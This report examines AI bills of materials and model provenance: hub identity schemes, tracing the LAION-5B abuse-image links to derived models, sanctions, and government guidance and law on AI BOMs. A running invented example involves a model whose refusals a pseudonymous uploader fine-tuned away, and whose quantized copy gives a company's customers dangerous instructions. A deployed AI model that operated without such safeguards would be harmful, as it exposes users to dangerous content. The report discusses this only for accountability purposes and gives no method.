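A hub could ask uploaders for more identification as their models reach more people. Since about 1.5% of Hugging Face repositories account for nearly all downloads, a rule for popular models would not affect most hobbyists. But it would come too late for the first few thousand users, and a modifier could stay under the threshold by spreading copies over several accounts. A rule based on risk, such as one for models without refusals, would apply earlier but would require the hub to test every upload.

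There are also several options between a legal name and a throwaway account:

- The hub verifies organisations and leaves individuals alone. This helps users find the real Aldermoor but adds nothing about smallbits or quietfox.
- The hub charges an entry fee for each new name. Friedman and Resnick show that newcomers can then be trusted from the start, but the fee keeps out people who would gain little from taking part, which probably includes many hobbyists.
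- The hub checks a person's identity privately and vouches for a public pseudonym. Users never see the legal name, but the hub has to store it safely.
- A certifying body gives each person a single pseudonym for each community, with no visible connection to their real name. Friedman and Resnick call these "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers and describe how to issue them with standard encryption.

The single pseudonym looks like the best fit for model hubs because, if the hub banned quietfox, the same person couldn't come back under another name. Somebody would still have to check that each applicant is a different person, and people could buy or borrow other people's identifiers. AI agents that publish models make this harder. Kalu and colleagues accept that their system would first need stable identities for agents, and they suggest judging an agent together with its operator.

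None of these pseudonyms would give Marlowe's customer somebody to sue, unless the hub was willing or obliged to reveal the name.

### Tracing a fault from a dataset to its models

Records are much more useful when no one in the chain is anonymous and someone finds a fault later. The clearest test so far is LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train image generators. LAION (2023), the non-profit that published it, says the dataset consists of more than 5.85 billion links to content on the public web and contains no images.

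In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. LAION (2024) cites his figure of 1,008 confirmed or likely cases, or about one link in 5.8 million. Nobody could have found these links by reading the documentation. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compare an image's fingerprint with databases of known abuse material.

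Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presented the case as an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their training data. This criticism is only partly fair to Stable Diffusion, the best-known model involved, because the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face names the English part of LAION-5B as the training data and warns that LAION-5B contains adult material. An AI BOM would have listed the same dataset in a searchable field, and the entry would not have stood out until December 2023.

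After the discovery, a company with good AI BOMs could have followed the recorded links from LAION-5B to the models trained on it and their derivatives, then checked its own systems for them. Frankel claims that most companies had no systematic way to make that check and couldn't say whether they used Stable Diffusion. He has a product to sell, but the claim is plausible. He also lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the models built on LAION-5B, but LAION says DALL-E's developers don't disclose how they assembled their data. Without a record from OpenAI, outsiders can't confirm whether DALL-E 2 was built on LAION-5B.

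The tracing is only as good as the links. If modifiers record a share p of them and the gaps fall at random, a search finds

pⁿ

of the models that are n links away from the dataset. For a quantized copy of a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, n is 3. If 90% of links are on record, the search finds 73% of such copies, but at 30% it finds fewer than 3%.

Stable Diffusion also shows why the parent model matters as much as the dataset. Version 1.5 was fine-tuned on a subset that LAION had selected for attractive images, but it started from the weights of version 1.2. Version 1.2 had started from version 1.1, which was trained on the whole English part of the dataset. A record listing only the last round of training would have made version 1.5 look less exposed than it was.

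Even a perfect AI BOM wouldn't have shown whether a model had learned from any of the abuse images. The first stage of version 1.1 ran for 237,000 steps. At the 2,048 images per step given in the model card, it processed at most 485 million images, less than a quarter of the roughly 2 billion in the English part. An investigator would need a log of individual images to know which ones it processed.

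LAION had something close to this for the dataset. In early 2023 it had computed a hash of every image to guard against people swapping in false ones. After the Stanford report, child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes of known material, and Thiel sent more. LAION found 2,236 matching links and removed them without having to open any. It calls this number an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. An AI BOM with one hash for the whole dataset would have identified the version but wouldn't have allowed this search.

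The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. People who hold a dataset derived from the original can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete whatever the new version lacks. Because LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, the comparison doesn't reveal which of the removed links led to abuse images. The weights of models already trained on the old version had no equivalent repair.

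### Who wants an AI BOM enough to write or request one

LAION had good reason to help once the fault was public, but it is harder to get people to write records before anything goes wrong. Allan Friedman (not the Friedman of the pseudonym paper) spent over a decade in the US government promoting software bills of materials, and now advises companies on them. In CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape ‘ingredient lists’ for AI models*, he describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which nobody provides the data because nobody asks for it, and nobody asks because nobody provides it.

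In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose working on supply and demand at the same time. On the supply side, they want developers, buyers and toolmakers to agree on a minimum set of fields, so that suppliers don't have to prepare a different record for each customer. They acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data as a trade secret. The fields on where data came from will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models.

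Their answer is to record each gap as a "known unknown". The memo's examples include models that unknown people have modified in unknown ways, which describes Heron-Free-4bit exactly. A company that sold Marlowe a finished assistant built on that model could write this entry without quietfox's help. Marlowe could then ask why its supplier had chosen a model of unknown origin, and the supplier, unlike quietfox, would have to answer if it wanted the sale.

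Friedman and Leiserson would have buyers begin with a modest contract term requiring the supplier to know what is in its AI systems and be able to answer questions about it, but not to hand over the whole list. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory of software. They concede that the contract term relies on the supplier's word, and they want it to lead to a full AI BOM later.

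A full AI BOM gives the buyer a simpler test. If Marlowe finds a model in the product that the BOM doesn't list, the supplier may be in breach of contract even if the model has done no harm.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that suppliers rarely provide SBOMs unless contracts require them. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), the host, who works for a company that makes SBOM tools, recalls someone from an aircraft manufacturer telling him that its suppliers refused to provide them. He attributed this to contracts that didn't require SBOMs, though he now sees more that do. His guest, Friedman, complains that buyers don't make enough use of the records they get, and blames security vendors. He knows of only one asset management tool that can read SBOM data. In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), he adds that the companies that once sold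 only SBOM tools have all changed course because they realised that customers need to use an SBOM, not just have one.

A free download involves no contract, so none of this pressure reaches quietfox or smallbits directly.

### Takedowns, revoked keys and lost contracts

A takedown is the most visible sanction, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows its limits. The Stanford researchers, quoted by Courthouse News, wanted people to stop distributing, "where feasible", models based on it that lacked safety measures. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed the model from Hugging Face only in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report and days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models.

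Other accounts re-uploaded the model. The copy of the model card cited above comes from one of these mirrors, whose uploader disclaims any connection with Runway. The uploader of another, *Stable Diffusion v1.5* on Hugging Face, describes it as an archive made after Runway took down the original page. A hub could use hashes to block exact copies, but a quantized version would get past that check. Signatures can even work against a takedown. If Runway had signed the release, anyone could have confirmed that a mirror held the genuine files, which would have made the mirrors more attractive.

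Revoking a key means telling verifiers to stop accepting it. This is mainly a remedy for theft, and it hurts a signer only if people know and look for that signer's key. Aldermoor would have to explain the revocation to its customers, whereas quietfox could just make a new key. Keyless signing leaves no lasting key to revoke, so each verifier has to remove the account from its own list of accepted signers. People who don't check signatures won't notice either change.

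A hub can also close an account. That would deprive smallbits of two years of work and the audience that came with it, but it would mean nothing to quietfox, who had already deleted the only model on the account.

Losing a contract is probably the strongest of these sanctions, but it falls on the seller of the product, not on whoever altered the model. The seller does bear some responsibility, because it chose to rely on an account with no history. A supplier that has lost a customer over a model like Heron-Free-4bit also has good reason to check who made the next one. When suppliers check, quietfox's work reaches fewer people, even though nobody has found quietfox.

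## Government guidance and requirements for AI bills of materials

Governments can require AI BOMs by law or as a condition of buying software. Most of what they have published on AI BOMs so far is guidance, which nobody has to follow. A procurement condition applies to companies that want the contract, while a law can also apply to companies that don't sell to the government. It isn't always obvious which of these a document is, since some guidance uses the word "must" and some laws only set conditions for government contracts.

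### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", its name for an AI BOM. There are 50 elements in seven clusters. The group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) had set out the concept, and experts from the agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026.

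| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, signature, format and date |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its producer, parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | The identity, origin, properties and licence of each model |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The identity, origin, content and sensitivity of each dataset |
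| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

None of the 50 "minimum elements" is mandatory, despite the name. The agencies state that they are creating no requirement, standard or law. The list is still useful to a buyer who doesn't know what to ask for, and it is the closest thing so far to the common set of fields that Friedman and Leiserson wanted developers and buyers to agree on. ANSSI, the French agency, warns in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that the list will probably change as AI does.

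The dataset elements are the name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Provenance covers who created the data, where it came from, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how they generated any synthetic part. Sensitivity includes personal data, copyrighted material and anything related to national security. The statistical properties, such as the mean and skewness, suit tables of numbers much better than the web text that language models train on.

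The parent model has no element of its own. It belongs under "Model description", along with the model's capabilities, weaknesses, intended uses and software packages. A record could therefore have a long description of the model's abilities that never names the parent. This is a real risk, since nearly all the descriptions Erfan and colleagues counted were placeholders. Even when the parent is named, software would have to interpret prose to find it.

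The metadata cluster is a better place to record a parent model. One of its elements records relationships between components, including that one is "largely derived from" another. The agencies seem to have had modified programs in mind, but an author could use the element for a parent model, and both SPDX and CycloneDX have a structured field for the link. It would help if the agencies told authors to do this in the next version of the list.

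### The model elements for Heron-Free-4bit

In the invented chain, smallbits quantized Heron-Free and published it with a one-line card. The table shows what smallbits could have entered in the Models cluster with a little more effort.

| Element | What smallbits could enter | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Heron-Free-4bit | Yes |
| Identifier | A package URL with the commit and file name | Yes |
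| Version | The commit, or a version number | Yes |
| Timestamp | The date of the conversion | Yes |
| Producer | The account names smallbits and quietfox, and probably Aldermoor | Partly |
| Description | Heron-Free as the parent and Heron as a likely ancestor, but no tested limitations | Partly |
| Hash value | The hash of the finished file | Yes |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Yes |
| Properties | A transformer with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits | Yes |
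| Input and output | Text, the context length and the tokenizer | Yes |
| Training | At most a link to Aldermoor's card, with nothing on quietfox's fine-tuning | Partly |
| Licence | Whatever label quietfox chose | Partly |
| External references | Links to Heron-Free and to Heron | Yes |

Smallbits could complete nine of the thirteen elements, mostly by using a program to copy them from the files. The other four, which matter most for accountability, cover who made the model, what it came from, how it was trained and the terms for using it. Smallbits depends on quietfox for all four.

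A partial record would still have helped Marlowe. If smallbits had recorded that an account called quietfox fine-tuned the model by an unknown method, Marlowe would have had good reason to test the model's refusals before putting the assistant on its website. The cluster has no element for the conversion, so details such as the importance matrix would have to go in the description or the properties.

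### The autonomy element

The working group considered an element recording how much an AI system decides or does without a person. It accepted that this information would help a company judge how much damage a compromised system could do, particularly with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It left the element out because countries may handle the subject differently, including through safety requirements.

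The omission is a pity, because a model that can only write text and one that can delete files need different precautions, even if they have the same weights. The omission has little effect on people who use SPDX, whose AI profile already has an optional field for autonomy. Such a field should describe the system as well as the model. For example, the Heron-Free-4bit file doesn't determine whether Marlowe's assistant can only answer questions or can also cancel a customer's flight.

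### The 2026 minimum elements for ordinary software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) on 29 July, with 17 partner agencies, including India's and South Korea's, as co-authors. The list replaces one from 2021 and has 17 data fields, ten of them new. The new fields include a hash and a licence for each component and the signature of whoever wrote the SBOM. Like the G7 list, it creates no requirements.

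The general list applies to all software, including open-source and AI software, but adds no fields for models or datasets. CISA refers readers to the G7 document for those. A company with an AI product would therefore use the general list for its libraries and other programs and add the G7 elements for its models and data.

The general list fits derivative models badly. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter published by itself needs its parent model, so the parent is a dependency, but Heron-Free-4bit runs without Heron or Heron-Free, so neither of them is. CISA suggests that authors record copied code as though it were a separately named component. A careful author could perhaps do the same for a parent model, but few would think to do so.

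CISA also wants each component to have only one organisation listed as its producer, to distinguish between components with the same name. The G7 list allows several producers and gives the companies involved in pretraining and fine-tuning as examples. The G7 version is better for a model that several organisations have worked on in turn.

The most useful change for models is that authors should now state whether they lack a piece of information or are withholding it. The 2021 list let them mark information as a "known unknown", which left recipients unable to tell the difference. If nobody can tell who produced an open-source component, the author should mark its provenance as unknown.

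### India's guidelines for government suppliers

*Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (version 2.0, dated 9 July 2025), from India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, comes closer to a requirement. It states that an AI BOM "must" accompany every AI product supplied to government, the public sector or essential services. But this sentence appears under the heading "Recommendations", and the agency elsewhere encourages departments to make bills of materials a mandatory part of purchasing. The guidelines are best understood as ready-made contract terms, which bind a supplier once a department puts them in a contract.

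CERT-In lists 19 elements for an AI BOM. Several, such as uses to avoid and the environmental impact of training, are more demanding than anything in the G7's Models cluster. The list includes a digital signature on the model or the AI BOM, but not a hash or a parent model.

Lineage appears only among the best practices, where it means keeping track of a model's versions, retraining and modifications. This covers what a developer has done to its own model more than which models it was derived from. A supplier could list Heron-Free-4bit, name smallbits as the developer and complete every other element without mentioning quietfox.

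In an example from the chapter on ordinary software, a fictional contractor called TechGenius builds an application for a government body from the products of three other companies. Two of those companies provide no SBOM, so TechGenius writes the missing SBOMs itself. A contractor could do the same for a model whose modifier kept no records. It could report only what it could find out, but the government would at least have a named company to question about the gaps.

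CERT-In also recommends that public bodies build their own internal AI BOM from the supplier's, keep it up to date and audit it. The public body would still have this copy if a modifier like quietfox later deleted the repository.

### US federal purchasing rules since 2021

In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. The order directed the Commerce Department to publish minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the department did that July. It also called for guidance under which suppliers would give buyers an SBOM for each product. The White House budget office, OMB, followed with two memoranda, M-22-18 in 2022 and M-23-16 in 2023.

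Those memoranda required agencies to collect a form from software producers before using certain products. In it, the producer attested that it followed secure development practices. An agency could also ask for an SBOM if it thought the software important enough.

OMB changed its policy on 23 January 2026, when its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). The memorandum makes the head of each agency ultimately responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. It also rescinds both earlier memoranda, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

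According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB reasoned that the old rules had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had not addressed the danger of insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

The rescission ended agencies' duty to collect the form, not a federal SBOM mandate. Agencies can still write contracts that require a current SBOM on request, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), and they must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware. A supplier may now get a detailed request from one agency and none from the next, which makes it harder to justify preparing good records in advance.

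Six months later, CISA urged organisations to request SBOMs that meet its new, longer list. Because this was advice, it did not contradict OMB's removal of an obligation, but suppliers could understandably find the message confusing.

### The proposal for defence contracts

The most demanding American proposal was *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), which Representative Janelle Bynum of Oregon proposed adding to the annual defence bill on 25 June. It would have barred the Department of Defense from signing, renewing or extending any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have had to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

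The record would have to be machine-readable and detailed enough for the department to judge the effect of a newly discovered vulnerability. It would list each model's supplier, origin, lineage, licence and "integrity reference", presumably a hash. Each dataset would need twelve entries, including its creator, country of origin and processing history. The contractor would also have to describe any AI agents and what they can read, write and execute, which covers much of what the G7 left out.

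Unlike the G7 and Indian lists, Bynum's makes lineage a separate entry. It has no provision for information the contractor doesn't have. Read strictly, it would have kept a model like Heron-Free-4bit out of defence products, because nobody could supply its full lineage or training data. It might also have kept out many leading commercial models whose developers won't disclose their training data. The department would probably have had to allow exceptions or accept vague answers.

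The amendment apparently never reached a vote. Under the rule reproduced in House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), the House could consider only amendments that the Rules Committee had selected. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the amendments for the floor, has none by Bynum in its alphabetical part, where Burlison's (number 81) is followed directly by Calvert's (number 82).

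The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate on its own version fell short on 14 July, at 50 to 46. By 24 July the Senate had taken no further step towards debate, and neither version had become law.

Although the amendment was not adopted, a separate US Senate bill with the same aim, *To provide for the delivery of artificial intelligence functional bills of materials* (2026), began its passage on 6 August. US defence contractors currently have no general legal duty to supply an AI BOM under either proposal.

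### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has gone further and required SBOMs by law. According to CISA's summary, the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, obliges manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. These products include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The EU's AI Act separately requires documentation from some AI developers.

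The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties, including the SBOM duty, apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM has to be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but market surveillance authorities can ask to see it.

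The SBOM that the Act requires is a much smaller record than an AI BOM. It doesn't have to include a model's parent or training data. The Act also defines software as computer code, and whether a file of weights counts is debatable. If it does, a manufacturer could list Heron-Free-4bit as a top-level dependency without mentioning Heron-Free or Heron.

How the Act would treat open-source publishers was a major concern while the EU was drafting it. The final text covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A publisher who charges for support, or who accepts donations that exceed costs with the intention of making a profit, may count as commercial even if the software is free. A publisher who gives software away and makes no money from it does not count as commercial.

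The Act sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source products intended for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but don't face the Act's fines. An individual can't be a steward. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as placing it on the market, so a hub doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties for every file its users upload.

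None of this applies to Quietfox, because Quietfox is a person who published a free model and earned nothing from it. CISA makes the same distinction in a footnote, where manufacturers in the EU sense are only a subset of software producers.

An assistant that exists only on Marlowe's website is probably outside the Act, which doesn't generally cover ordinary websites. If Marlowe instead built the model into a phone app for European travellers, it would count as a manufacturer and would need an SBOM. It would also have to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free ones from people the Act doesn't regulate.

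### Modifiers who sell nothing

| Measure | Status | Who has to act | Does it reach quietfox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements | Guidance | Nobody | No |
| CISA's minimum elements | Guidance | Nobody | No |
| CERT-In's guidelines | Guidance for purchasing | Suppliers whose contracts adopt it | Only through a supplier |
| M-26-05 | US purchasing policy | Agencies, and suppliers if an agency asks | Only through a supplier |
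| Bynum's amendment | Proposed procurement condition | Defence contractors | Only through a contractor, and not in force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Manufacturers in the EU market | Only through a manufacturer |

None of these measures would require quietfox to write anything, but they can make sellers less willing to use quietfox's model. A contractor who has to name a model's parent models will probably prefer Heron, which comes from a known company, to Heron-Free-4bit, even if the smaller file runs on cheaper hardware.

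The strength of this effect depends largely on what the contractor may do when information is missing. Under CISA's guidance it can write "unknown" and proceed, although the buyer may treat the record as incomplete. Bynum's amendment would not have allowed this. Such a rule would push undocumented models out of defence products more effectively, but it would also tempt a contractor under time pressure to make up an ancestor model. It seems better to allow "unknown" and let each buyer decide when it is acceptable. A department might accept an unknown fine-tune in a tool that summarises its own press releases but refuse one in any tool that answers questions from the public.

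A government could reach quietfox directly only by regulating the publishing of models or by making hubs check their users' uploads. Regulating publishing would burden many harmless hobbyists and be hard to enforce against someone using a pseudonym in another country. Making hubs check uploads would be easier to enforce because there are few large hubs, but the EU chose not to treat hosting as a sale.

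### Cost, secrecy and paper compliance

Good figures on the cost of AI BOMs are scarce. Bynum's amendment would have ordered a report on the estimated cost of writing AI BOM requirements into the department's software purchasing rules, which suggests that its drafters didn't have a number. The cost would certainly vary by field. A program can fill in a name, a hash and a context length at almost no cost, but tracing the training data of somebody else's model takes a person's time and may fail. In the case study that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe, software could complete only 40% of the fields for third-party models.

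A large defence contractor can handle that work more easily than a company with five employees. CERT-In's advice to automate where possible and start with the most important or riskiest models is sensible, but it means some models will have no record for years.

Companies also worry, reasonably, about giving away secrets. A list of datasets can help a competitor, and Bynum's amendment also asked for the accounts, permissions and credentials that an AI system uses, which would greatly help an attacker. The amendment therefore called for strict access controls on the records, and CERT-In recommends encrypting such records. CISA lets authors withhold information as long as they disclose that they have done so.

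These protections make accountability harder. If only the buyer can see a record, a researcher who discovers a poisoned dataset can't look up which products depend on it, and Marlowe's customer can't find out which model gave the dangerous instructions. One compromise would be to publish each model's name, hash and parent and keep the rest confidential. Those three entries rarely reveal much about a product's design, although Cursor might have objected to listing Kimi as its model's parent before users discovered the connection.

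The hardest objection to answer is that suppliers will produce documents instead of improving security. OMB complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", in a passage quoted by GovCIO Media's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting*. OMB was describing the rescinded software rules, but the complaint would apply at least as well to an AI BOM that a supplier generated from a copied model card.

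The G7 agencies acknowledge that an AI BOM isn't enough unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. CISA explains that an author's signature shows where an SBOM came from and that nobody has altered it. Its minimum elements don't include checks of the SBOM's accuracy, but CISA still expects recipients to be able to rely on the data because the tools have improved since 2021. That seems optimistic even for ordinary software, where most studies have found errors in generated SBOMs.

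Agencies can best answer OMB by checking some of the entries in an AI BOM. An agency could hash the model file that a supplier has installed and compare it with the hash in the AI BOM. This takes a few minutes and would expose a supplier who listed one model and installed another. For a more important system, the agency could compare the weights with those of the declared parent, or run its own test of the model's refusal rate. Suppliers who expect these checks have a reason to keep the record accurate, and the agency would need to check only a sample of its contracts.
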